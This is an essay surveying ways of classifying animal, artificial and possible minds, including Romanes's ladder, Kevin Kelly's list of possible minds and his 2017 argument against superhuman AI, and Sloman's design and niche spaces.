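# Taxonomies of minds: classifying animal, artificial and possible intelligences without taking humans as the measure

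## What a taxonomy of minds is, and how one can favour humans

A taxonomy of minds sorts minds into kinds or places them relative to one another. "Mind" here broadly means any system that takes in information, keeps some of it and uses it to act. This includes crows, ant colonies and large language models (AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to answer and act), whether or not they are conscious. The usage is close to that of comparative cognition, the experimental study of how mental abilities differ between species.

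People build such schemes partly to compare minds that have little in common. A swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network that reads medical images, for example, differ in body, senses and task. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) asks how to evaluate both fairly, and in a way that predicts how well a system will perform a task. Other researchers are more interested in which kinds of mind are missing. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) plots cells, brains and machines on diagrams with large empty regions. It interprets many of these gaps as combinations that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced, though it allows that physical limits may make some of them impossible.

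### Four forms of taxonomy

A list of kinds, such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly's list of possible minds, only names types of mind. It can include very strange ones, but it doesn't show how much they differ from one another.

A single scale ranks all minds from lowest to highest. George Romanes, a naturalist and friend of Charles Darwin, drew one up in the 1880s. Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* reproduces his table, which puts dogs and anthropoid apes at level 28; monkeys, cats and elephants at 27; birds at 25; ants and their relatives at 24; and fish at 21.

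A profile gives each mind a separate score on each of several dimensions, which are respects in which minds can differ by degree. Meertens and colleagues propose profiles of "awareness", by which they mean a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. A system may score very high on one dimension and close to zero on another, and the researchers decline to ask which system is more aware overall.

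A space represents each dimension as an axis on a diagram, which biologists call a morphospace. Solé and colleagues' morphospace covers mostly brainless systems, including bacteria, slime moulds and organoids (lab-grown tissues that resemble organs), and its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The positions are only relative, so the diagram shows that one system is further along an axis than another, but not by how much. A space holds much the same information as a set of profiles, but it also shows where there are no minds.

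### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things on a single scale of perfection, with humans at the top, and medieval writers extended it down to minerals and up through the angels to God. This scale is usually called the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, or the great chain of being. Similar orders existed outside the Western tradition. Li Shizhen, a sixteenth-century Chinese physician, arranged animals "from humble to noble", starting with insects and ending with humans. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* traces his order to a cosmology in which nature proceeds from the fundamental to the derived, without any idea of common descent.

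Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree. He once wrote "Never say lower or higher" in the margin of a book, but according to Evolving Thoughts' *Rise of the planet of the moralists 3*, he often failed to follow his own advice. Psychologists also continued to rank minds as lower or higher. *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology* identifies a book John Bascom published in 1878 as the first American book devoted to comparative psychology. Its subtitle was *The Growth and Grades of Intelligence*. Romanes's levels followed within a few years.

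The ladder was still in use in the 1960s, when M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of learning problem. In serial reversal learning, the rewarded choice keeps switching, and the test is whether the animal gets quicker at following the switch. In probability learning, each choice is rewarded only some of the time. Bitterman classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when choosing between places and fishlike when choosing between visual cues. He concluded from results like these that new modes of adjustment appear earlier in spatial problems "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

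William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of talking in a 1969 paper arguing that comparative psychology had no theory. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, sets out their reasoning. All living species sit at the tips of the evolutionary tree, so none is higher than another. Nor do they form a single line of descent; rats, for example, did not descend from goldfish. Arranging living animals in order from fish to monkey therefore does not show how intelligence evolved.

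Macphail accepted the criticism but thought Bitterman's experiments still had a sound purpose without the ladder. Many psychologists at the time assumed that there are no qualitative differences in how animals learn. A single clear qualitative difference between any two species would refute that, and comparing distantly related species is a sensible way to look for one.

Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defended a version of the ladder. He argued for ranking animals by "grades", levels of complexity and behavioural flexibility defined without regard to ancestry. He granted that the criteria for a grade are subjective, and his own proposal shows the difficulty. An earlier scheme had five levels, with all primates in the top one. Greenberg thought this ignored the variety of primate behaviour, so he split the top level into primates without language, apes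 that use language, and *Homo sapiens*. This added finer distinctions at the level that includes humans, and based them on language.

Hodos and Campbell's argument rules out treating a scale of intelligence as a line of ancestry, but it does not show that the abilities of living species cannot be ranked. Macphail allowed that a species able to solve a wider range of problems than another could reasonably be called more intelligent, although he also held that experiments had found no difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* describes a dominant approach in comparative psychology that still treats intelligence as a general capacity varying by degree across the tree of life. In AI, the phrase "human-level" rests on the same assumption. Meertens and colleagues criticise the phrase for presupposing a single dimension, and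 Kelly has attacked the idea of a ladder of intelligence on similar grounds.

### Anthropocentric and anthropomorphic error

The ladder is anthropocentric because it uses human abilities, tasks or values as the standard for judging other minds. Anthropomorphism is a different mistake: attributing human mental traits to something without adequate evidence. People easily make this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. Someone who decides that a crow cannot plan because it fails a test designed for children makes the opposite mistake, denying a mental trait without adequate evidence.

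Trying not to humanise other minds can lead people to underrate them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, suspect that some researchers underrate language models for this reason, though they consider the wish not to humanise them reasonable. An older example from animal psychology is Morgan's Canon, the rule that when two explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, one should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" faculties. On the usual reading, the rule ranks abilities instead of species. Many philosophers now reject it, in part because it is unclear what makes a faculty lower.

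The human standard may not even describe humans accurately. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring animals against an inflated idea of human cleverness.

Prejudice about materials is a separate problem. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses "Artificial Mind Blindness" for denying that a system has any psychological structure because it is not biological, and "Artificial Mind Projection" for inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour alone. Someone could show the blindness while readily crediting octopuses with minds, so correcting for a human yardstick would not cure it. The science writer Philip Ball does link the yardstick to projection, arguing in *The Space of Possible Minds* that failing to take a wider view of kinds of mind makes people more likely to anthropomorphise AI. That seems right, since someone whose only model is the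 human mind has little choice but to treat AI as human-like or deny that it has a mind.

### Where a scheme can favour humans

A taxonomy can favour humans first through its choice of dimensions. AI researchers have looked to humans for these from the start. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) points to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which judges a machine by human-like conversation, and to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers spoke of solving "problems now reserved for humans". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) openly takes its list of abilities from research on human cognition, while acknowledging that some of them may not matter for machines and that machines probably have processes humans lack. Such a list can leave out abilities that other minds have. Dolphins, for example, find their way by echo, but a taxonomy with no dimension for echolocation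 would give them no credit for it.

Someone also has to choose a scale's zero and units. Romanes matched his levels to stages of human infancy, so that a dog equals a child of fifteen months, a bird one of eight months and a fish one of twelve weeks. Such a scale can only show how far an animal has progressed towards human adulthood. A modern counterpart is to give full marks to any system that matches the scores of a human sample on the same tasks. A system that far exceeds this human baseline then gets the same mark as one that just reaches it.

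Tests can mislead even when the dimension they measure is fair. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a visible mark on an animal and watches whether it uses its reflection to remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf note that an animal may fail because it has no motive to remove the mark. They also describe a 2022 study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in 2023, the models did as well as people or better. Evaluators can also discount a right answer because the system reached it by an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism" and counter that a network with a general method for adding can add, whether or not humans use that method.

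One could object that humans are the only available standard, because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they deny that an ability should have to resemble the human version to count. This answer works well for testing one ability at a time. It is less helpful for choosing the full list of abilities, since a search that starts from human abilities may never find one that humans lack.

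Weighting, the importance given to each dimension when a profile becomes a single number, is the remaining place where humans can gain an advantage.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose three minds have the following scores. All the numbers are invented, and X is a human.

| | Language | Memory span | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (human) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 9 | 7 |

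X does at least as well as Y on every dimension and better on two of them, so X dominates Y. If the weights are *p* for language, *q* for memory span and *r* for self-maintenance, all greater than zero, X's weighted total exceeds Y's by 2*p* + 2*q*. This difference is always positive, so no choice of such weights can put Y ahead.

X and Z each score higher than the other on some dimension, so their ranking depends on the weights. X's lead over Z is 5*p* − 3*q* − 2*r*, which is zero when the weights are equal. A small change in the weights can then put either one ahead.

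| Weights (*p*, *q*, *r*) | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | X, Y, Z |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 6.0 | X, Z, Y |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | Z, X, Y |

Depending on the weights, Z can rank first, second or last without any change in its abilities. Three minds can be ranked in six orders, but positive weights can produce only the three that put X above Y.

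Equal weights mean little until someone has fixed the units, so they may be less neutral than they look. If memory span is counted in half-steps, every memory score doubles, and the equally weighted sums become 25 for X, 19 for Y and 28 for Z. This breaks the tie, although the weights haven't changed. There are also formal limits on how neutral any such choice can be. Capping scores at the human level distorts the comparison more. If X's scores count as full marks, Z's 9 and 7 fall to 6 and 5, and X now dominates Z as well. Under that rule, a human beats or ties with every possible mind, whatever the weights or test results.

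Dominance doesn't depend on the weights, but it does depend on which dimensions are in the table. If we add a column for echolocation in which Y outscores X, X no longer dominates Y. Dominance becomes rarer as columns are added. If scores on different dimensions were independent and never tied, one of any two minds would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three dimensions, and one time in 512 with ten. It may well be that real abilities are correlated, which would make dominance more common. Much of the case for a single scale therefore rests on the empirical claim that abilities rise and fall together even across very different minds.

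## Kevin Kelly's list of possible minds

In February 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, started a list of possible minds and posted it on his blog, The Technium, as *A Taxonomy of Minds*. He based the list on the assumption that a mind that is better on some dimensions will be worse on others.

Kelly found it hard to imagine how a mind could be superior to a human one, and he thought sorting the varieties of mind would help. He wanted to cover animal, machine and possible minds, especially the "transhuman" ones that science fiction writers have invented. He pictured landing on an alien planet and having to describe or measure the intelligences there.

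Kelly's list has 29 short entries, from a "super fast human mind" to a vast mind that communicates faster than light. He warned that they were in no order, might contradict each other and mixed single examples with whole classes, and he asked readers to send him more. Several entries depend on the word "supercritical". He doesn't define it, but it seems to mean past some threshold of intelligence. The only animal on the list is half of a machine-animal "symbiont".

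A second version, with 26 entries, appears in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium that was first published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017. Kelly drew it from his 2016 book *The Inevitable*. Based on a rough matching, 24 entries carry over from the 2007 list. Five are dropped, including the faster-than-light mind and the mind with both general intelligence and self-awareness. The two new entries are a mind that can copy itself exactly but not improve itself, and a mind that can create a greater mind but isn't self-aware enough to imagine it.

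Some of Kelly's rewording changes the meaning. In 2007 the "Borg", a collective mind named after the one in *Star Trek*, was not self-aware. In 2017 its members are "very aware" that they form a unity, and the hive mind lacks this awareness instead. The quantum-computing mind now has a logic that humans cannot understand, so its definition depends on the limits of human understanding. Kelly also introduced the 2017 entries as minds superior to humans in some way, but this doesn't fit all of them, since a mind that develops slowly and needs a protector until it matures sounds like a human child.

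### The dimensions behind the entries

Kelly never names dimensions for his list, but most entries imply one. The table below puts each entry under the dimension that seems most central to it, though some would fit in two rows.

| Implied dimension | Entries in 2007 | Entries in 2017 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 2 | A sped-up human mind; a mind so slow that it is "invisible" |
| Physical size | 2 | 1 | The smallest possible mind |
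| Number of component minds | 5 | 4 | A global mind made of many simple ones; clones that remain one mind |
| Self-awareness | 3 | 2 | General intelligence without self-awareness |
| Access to its own code or workings | 2 | 2 | A mind that can edit its own source code |
| Ability to make a greater mind | 4 | 5 | A mind whose creation can create a greater mind in turn |
| Dependence on others | 2 | 2 | A mind that serves one person and is useless to anyone else |
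| Material | 3 | 3 | Half machine and half animal; a quantum computer |
| Other (memory, prediction, emotion, lifespan) | 6 | 5 | A mind that never forgets; a logical mind without emotion |

Three of the 2007 entries describe ordinary humans: the mind with general intelligence and self-awareness, the mind that can imagine a greater one, and the mind that needs a protector while it develops. At least eight more describe a human mind with one feature changed. Kelly explicitly calls the super-fast mind human. Others lack emotion or self-awareness, or gain immortality, perfect memory for facts, access to all known facts, access to their own source code, or the ability to start a chain of ever greater minds.

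The entries furthest from humans are organised so differently that no single change to a human mind would produce any of them. They include a global mind made up of simple brains, a slow mind spread over great distances, the smallest possible mind, and "Storebit", which consists mainly of storage and memory. In The Technium's *What Comes After Minds?* (2008), Kelly called the human mind a "prison" because people use it as their standard for complexity and cannot see beyond it.

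Most entries fix one dimension and leave the others open. If each of the eight named dimensions had only two values, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a mind with access to its own code could belong to 128 of them. A real system can therefore match several entries at once. A language model that works as a personal assistant can run in many copies, look up a large share of known facts online, and describe a mind greater than itself. Kelly offers no test for self-awareness, so his list doesn't settle whether the model also counts as general intelligence without self-awareness. An ant colony is easier to place because it closely resembles the global mind made of simple minds.

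In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), who treats minds as software, reprints all 29 entries of Kelly's list in a survey of taxonomies. He comments that it "is really just a list of different minds", but adds that some of them had not appeared in other taxonomies. Both remarks seem fair. A reader can't tell from the list how far apart two minds are, or even which entry a mind belongs to. The list does suggest dimensions, such as the number of component minds, that a psychologist starting from tests of individual humans might never think of.

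### Greater minds and the landscape

Kelly took up the entries about making a greater mind in September 2008, in The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*. He distinguished minds by what they can do about a mind greater than themselves:

1. imagine or identify one;
2. imagine one but not design it;
3. design one;
4. generate one that creates a greater mind in its turn, and so on;
5. create a platform on which one emerges, without being able to design it.

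Kelly added the last type after conversations with the historian George Dyson, and both men thought it described what was happening with the web and Google. Humans can imagine a greater mind, but Kelly thought it unclear whether they can design one. We may not be intelligent enough to do so, as he assumes chimpanzees are not. A chain of ever greater minds might also stop, because a mind could make a better one that still isn't clever enough to take the next step.

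Kelly first pictured this as a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs. He doesn't believe intelligence is linear, so he replaced the ladder with a landscape of hills, a diagram from evolutionary biology. Each hill is a type of intelligence, and a mind's height on it shows how well the mind suits that type. A mind that improves in small steps climbs whichever hill it is on. At the top, every small change makes it worse, so it can get stuck there even if a higher hill is nearby. A less perfected mind might find it easier to change direction. Kelly admitted that nobody knows whether the real landscape is smooth or rugged.

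The landscape explains how a powerful mind could reach a dead end, which the list can't do. But it still relies partly on a single scale. Kelly calls some peaks higher than others, which requires a common measure of height for all types of mind. If height measured only how well a mind suits its own hill, the heights of different hills couldn't be compared.

The same problem affects every entry that mentions a "greater" mind. Defining a greater mind as one that dominates the lesser one could solve it, but Kelly doesn't do this, and in 2017 he came close to denying that such a mind could exist.

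### The 2017 argument against a single scale

Kelly wrote his 2017 essay to dispute the expectation that superhuman AI will soon take over. He identified five assumptions behind that expectation and countered each with a claim he called a heresy.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
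| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

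Kelly's argument depends mostly on his first answer. He names eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and asks how to rank them from least to most intelligent. He finds no scientific evidence for such a ranking, and says that researchers have many different measures for many types of cognition. The New Atlantis praised him for attacking "false reification", here the belief that intelligence is one bounded thing.

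Kelly's main example is the squirrel, which he says remembers exactly where it left several thousand acorns, for years. He gives no source, and "for years" is probably too long, since squirrels hoard mainly to get through the coming winter. But his argument holds even if squirrels remember much less than he claims. If they beat humans at even one kind of memory, and humans beat them at reasoning, then neither dominates the other, and which ranks higher depends on how the two abilities are weighted.

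This shows that one line can't represent every ability. A single scale could still be useful, since one number might predict most of what a mind can do, with acorns as an exception. Kelly was once more sympathetic to this idea. In *Inevitable Minds* (The Technium, 2009), he quoted Macphail, B. F. Skinner and others on how similar learning is across species, and concluded that "a more universal mind" lies beneath the specialities. In 2017 he allowed that animals might share a general intelligence, but objected that nobody had a measure for it. That is a reason for doubt, but not evidence that general intelligence doesn't exist.

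Kelly also rejects the ladder of evolution in favour of a disk, which the biologist David Hillis devised from DNA data. The earliest life is at the centre, lineages branch outwards with time, and every living species is on the rim. Cockroaches and bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans, so Kelly calls them equally evolved.

Hodos and Campbell made much the same point in 1969, and it has the same limit here, because distance from the centre of the disk measures time, not ability. Cheetahs and tortoises are both on the rim, but cheetahs are faster. We can learn even less from ancestry about AI systems, which are not on the disk at all.

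Kelly also describes human intelligence as "stuck in the corner somewhere" of the space of all possible intelligences, as the Earth is at the edge of a galaxy. He had used the corner image before in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015), where he conceded that people call human intelligence general-purpose because it can solve more kinds of problem than any other mind they have met.

Nobody has mapped this space, so nobody knows where humans are in it. Even if humans were near the edge, that would mean very little. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and minds are spread evenly and independently, the share of minds at least 0.05 away from both ends of every dimension is 0.9 to the power of the number of dimensions. That is about 35% with ten dimensions and about 0.003% with a hundred. In a space with as many dimensions as Kelly imagines, nearly every mind would therefore be close to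 some edge, and a mind with the highest score on every dimension would be at a corner.

### The Princeton reply

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a short rebuttal on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's answers were true. It would only have to outperform humans, and could do so without being human-like or unlimited.

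This answers several of Kelly's arguments. He may well be right that a mind running on silicon can't reproduce human thinking in real time at a reasonable cost, but an AI can outperform people without thinking as they do. Physical limits on intelligence support his case only if they are close to the human level. He asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, but his own examples of calculators, search engines and squirrels each do something better than humans.

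Kelly's point about progress concerns what a superintelligence could achieve, not whether one could exist. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He notes that cells take months or years to respond to an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. His argument is good for medicine and particle physics but much weaker for mathematics and software, where people can check many results without waiting for a physical experiment.

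CITP leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate abilities, but holds that "smarter than humans" would still be meaningful if it were. A centre fielder, for example, has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with both accuracy and power, which are separate skills. Every major league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them, and so better at playing centre field. Adding more dimensions of ability makes this kind of dominance less likely, but never rules it out.

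A reader objected in the comments that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, whereas nobody has such a list for intelligence. Without one, it is hard to prove that one mind dominates another, because a sceptic can always propose another dimension. But the lack of a list is just as much of a problem for Kelly. He believes that many modes of thinking are still undiscovered, so he can't rule out a machine that is ahead on all of them.

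Kelly doesn't stick to the word "meaningless" either. Later in the essay he says that AIs most likely won't be superhuman, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero, but a meaningless statement can't have a probability. He seems to believe that no single entity will do everything humans do, only better. He compares AI to industrial machines, which as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, although no one machine beats an average person at everything.

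That prediction could turn out to be right, but it matters less than Kelly suggests, because a mind doesn't have to dominate another to count as smarter. An AI that was better than people at science, programming and persuasion, but hopeless at finding acorns, would not dominate squirrels or perhaps even humans, but most people would still call it smarter. CITP expects machines to pass humans in more and more dimensions, with no single moment of overtaking.

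### General minds against specialised ones

Kelly's prediction rests on his principle that trade-offs rule. In 2007 he stated a weak form of it, that one mind cannot do everything perfectly well. This is hard to dispute, but a mind can be imperfect at everything and still better than humans at everything. By 2017 he was making the stronger claim that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones, and that a Swiss-army-knife intelligence would do many things passably and none very well.

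The strong form only follows if the minds have similar resources. Suppose a general mind divides its resources equally among ten abilities, a specialist puts everything into one, and both use their resources equally well. If their totals are the same, the specialist is better at its one ability. If the general mind has twenty times the total, it can put twice as much into each ability as any specialist does, and it outperforms every specialist. Abilities can also share parts, so that learning one makes another easier to learn. Reading comprehension, for example, helps with law, medicine and history.

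When Kelly wrote the essay, AI mostly fitted his principle. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, he says that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had so far reproduced only one type of cognition, the perception of patterns. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), later observed that landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, were each trained for a particular purpose. Sloan argues that language models changed this and that "generality has been achieved".

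One language model can do many different things, which supports him. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes early chatbots that could answer questions, write essays and rap lyrics, do students' homework and produce convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. But a Swiss-army-knife mind could also do all this badly, so comparing such systems with specialists is a harder test.

Matuschak's *What kinds of learning will be valuable* gives figures from November 2025 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. People with PhDs scored 65% on questions in their own field and 34% on questions outside it, which shows the trade-off Kelly describes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 92%. An exam is not the same as research, and on MMMU, which combines images and text, the best model scored 81% against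 83% for the median human expert. But Kelly's principle gives no reason to expect a generalist to come this close to experts or beat them.

Kelly's own recent writing on his blog, The Technium, goes further than these scores. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he says that the book-smartness of language models already "greatly exceeds" that of humans, and that one model can supply a whole country's worth of experts with PhDs. *Slop Style* (November 2026) describes AI agents that turn scientific papers into music videos. Kelly calls this "a job for a superhuman" because it takes at least five kinds of expertise, including science, composing, choreography and cinematography. In October 2026 he wrote that frontier models are by default generalists, aimed at everyone and all problems. His 2017 prediction that no AI would be general-purpose has failed, if "general-purpose" is taken in its ordinary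 sense.

Some of the principle still holds. A calculator does arithmetic with far less computation than a language model, and Kelly expects AIs to keep differing in which tasks they do quickly and efficiently. But a general model can use a calculator, which makes the calculator's ability part of its own. Kelly had better support for the claim that no machine beats humans at everything. In February 2026 he judged that AI had only a preliminary grasp of how physical objects behave and could not learn from its mistakes on the job as human employees do.

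### The pace of progress

In 2017 Kelly also said there was no evidence that intelligence was increasing exponentially, meaning that its power doubled at regular intervals. Only the inputs were growing that way. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known proponent of exponential progress, for evidence to the contrary, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so exponential growth in those adds levels at a linear rate. Kelly repeated the claim in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), written in November 2024, and concluded that "we have time".

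Kelly's claim that progress in AI is not exponential is hard to test because, as he says himself, intelligence has no agreed unit. Suppose an AI's score on an exam goes from 80% to 90% to 95% in successive years. This could be described as a slowdown, because the score rises by less each year, or as exponential improvement, because the error rate halves each year. Without a proper metric, neither Kelly nor his opponents can say whether progress is exponential.

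The cost of a given capability does have a unit. In October 2026 The Technium estimated that the computing required for a given capability halves about every eight months. If better hardware also halves the price of computing every two years, the cost of the capability halves every six months, since the two rates add up to 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 of a halving per month. Kelly's estimate is six to seven months. On these figures the cost falls by more than two thirds each year, which is an exponential improvement.

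This doesn't contradict what Kurzweil told him, since exponentially cheaper computing could still add only one new level at a time. But "we have time" doesn't follow from "not exponential", because steady progress will also pass the human level, and how soon depends on the size of the steps and the distance left. In November 2024 Kelly wrote that some AIs were "beginning" to reason and think abstractly. Fifteen months later he placed their knowledge-based reasoning far above that of humans. He has acknowledged some surprise at this. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026) quotes him as saying that deep learning "worked much better than anyone predicted".

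### Kelly's later dimensions

Kelly has since tried to name the dimensions that his list left implicit. For *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), published on The Technium, he asked ChatGPT to help him list the elements that might make up intelligence, and it suggested 49. The table's columns are families such as perception, reasoning, learning and safety, and its rows follow the stages of a thought, from sensing to reflection. Colours show how well engineers can already reproduce each element. Kelly expects the table to be missing many elements and suspects that some of the 49 overlap.

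A few months later he was working with three broad classes: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. The number of dimensions fell from 49 to three only because he chose broader divisions, without any new discovery about minds. This choice affects any comparison that counts dimensions. An AI ahead of humans only in reasoning from knowledge leads on one dimension of three, but it might lead on most of a longer list that divides such reasoning into many parts.

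Both schemes are also more human-centred than the 2007 list. Kelly chose his three classes because together they "can make something like a human intelligence". The 49 elements came from a language model, which learned about cognition mainly from what people have written. These elements don't obviously cover how many minds make up a collective or what material a mind runs on, which were among the least human-centred features of his original list.

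AI has turned out less alien than Kelly expected. In 2017 he predicted that most AIs would think very differently from humans, and he called this alienness their chief asset. In 2026 he wrote on The Technium that the intelligence of language models comes from the thinking that people had unintentionally stored in their texts. These models may still process that material in a way no human does, so they could be close to humans in a classification by ability but far from them in one by mechanism.

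## Sloman's space of possible minds, and sorting by design or origin

Kelly named many kinds of mind but explained little about how they would work. Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, had made that a central question in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". Murray Shanahan, who later responded with his own map, takes Sloman's phrase to cover animals, every AI that people might build, extraterrestrial minds, and minds that could have evolved but never did.

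### Many boundaries instead of one

Sloman proposed a space with many divisions and "not two but many extremes", as Ball (2022) describes it in *The Book of Minds*. The space includes thermostats and bacteria, so nobody has to decide first whether they count as minds. Sloman rejected two common views: that a single boundary separates things that have minds from things that don't, and that mind fades out smoothly from humans down to the simplest mechanisms.

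Consciousness is the usual candidate for a single boundary. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman uses the example of a sleepwalker to show why it doesn't work. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious, but also that anyone asleep is unconscious. Sloman concludes that the word covers a family of different notions, and instead of asking who has "it", he would ask many questions about particular capabilities.

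His discussion of introspection in the same paper helps explain why he doesn't accept a smooth continuum either. If introspection means using information about one's own state, a program that compares two stored values introspects, and so does every organism. But the program loses that information as soon as it decides. To notice that it has been stuck on a problem for an hour, a system needs a part that monitors the others while they run, and a way to record what it finds. Making the simple program faster, or having it compare more values, would not add that monitoring part.

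A monitoring part can be better or worse, and evolution presumably built such parts in small steps, but this only shows that some differences are matters of degree. Sloman's list of properties allows for such differences. Yampolskiy reproduces fifteen properties from the 1984 paper, and one of them, the complexity of stored instructions, is clearly a matter of degree. Yampolskiy gives the other fourteen as two-way contrasts, such as moving or stationary, serial or parallel, and able or unable to model others.

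Sloman wanted researchers to first catalogue what different minds can do, including things they do internally, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, and then work out which mechanisms produce these abilities. The mechanisms matter because a catalogue covers only the tasks that someone has thought to try. Two systems might give the same answers to every question so far, one by calculating and the other by looking the answers up in a table. Only someone who knows the mechanisms could predict that the second system will fail on a question outside its table.

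Sloman told Ball that other researchers had largely ignored his ideas. Ball disagrees, because several leading AI researchers now say the paper had a catalytic effect, but he also thinks the mapping of possible minds has barely begun.

### Designs and niches

Sloman later added a second space. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes design space, the ways a system could work, from niche space, the sets of requirements a system could meet. A niche in this sense is broader than a habitat, so even a chess program has one.

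| | Ant | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Find food, return to the nest, work with the colony | Choose strong, legal moves before time runs out |
| Surroundings | Change while the ant is acting | Stay fixed until someone moves |
| Useful features | Sensing and moving at the same time; fast alarm reactions | Searching future positions and comparing them |
| Typical weakness | False alarms | Missing a threat just beyond the depth of the search |

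Whether a feature is an advantage depends on the niche. An ant would probably do worse if it stopped to compare thousands of possible routes, and an alarm reaction would not help the chess program. Sloman describes alarm mechanisms as fast and possibly crude, so they will sometimes go off for no reason, but for an animal with predators the speed is worth the false alarms.

Comparing designs within one niche doesn't have to produce a ranking either. Suppose one chess program wins more often when games last an hour, and another wins more often when they last a minute. Sloman would report both facts, as a good consumer magazine does, rather than combine them into a single score, which would hide the difference and require choosing how to weight them.

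The ant's requirements come from the life of ants, so judging it by them doesn't rely on a human standard. But this method is little help in comparing minds from different niches. Every species that survives meets its own requirements well enough, and a thermostat meets its requirements almost perfectly. Someone also has to decide how broad a niche is. A chess program looks better if its niche is "chess" than if it is "board games", and it is hard to define any niche for a large language model that people use for almost everything.

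Sloman's programme also needs a shared vocabulary for describing requirements and designs, and in 2010 he wrote that researchers didn't have one. He expected the problem to be worse for machines, because artificial designs are less constrained than biological ones and so span a larger space.

### Human minds as a dot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the size of this space with a map. In the 2008 description that Yampolskiy quotes, a tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a slightly larger one contains all biological life. The rest of the map is "minds-in-general". The whole map lies inside a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it produces complex designs without having a mind.

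Yudkowsky gives humans a small region in the space of possible minds because they are a single sexually reproducing species and must share nearly the same brain design. AI systems don't have to share a design, so he infers that "AI" is not a natural class and that asking what AIs in general will do is a trick question.

He also argues from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits or fewer can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, a number with some 300 billion digits. Any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason for caution, but the number of chances alone doesn't show whether a claim is true. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program of any length can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so considering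 more programs won't turn up an exception.

A bigger problem is that the diagram assumes a measure of distance. Two programs that put a list of names in alphabetical order by different methods always give the same result, though their code may have almost nothing in common. They are far apart if distance means difference in code, but in the same place if it means difference in behaviour. Changing one character in either program could also make it sort the names backwards, so programs with nearly identical code can behave very differently.

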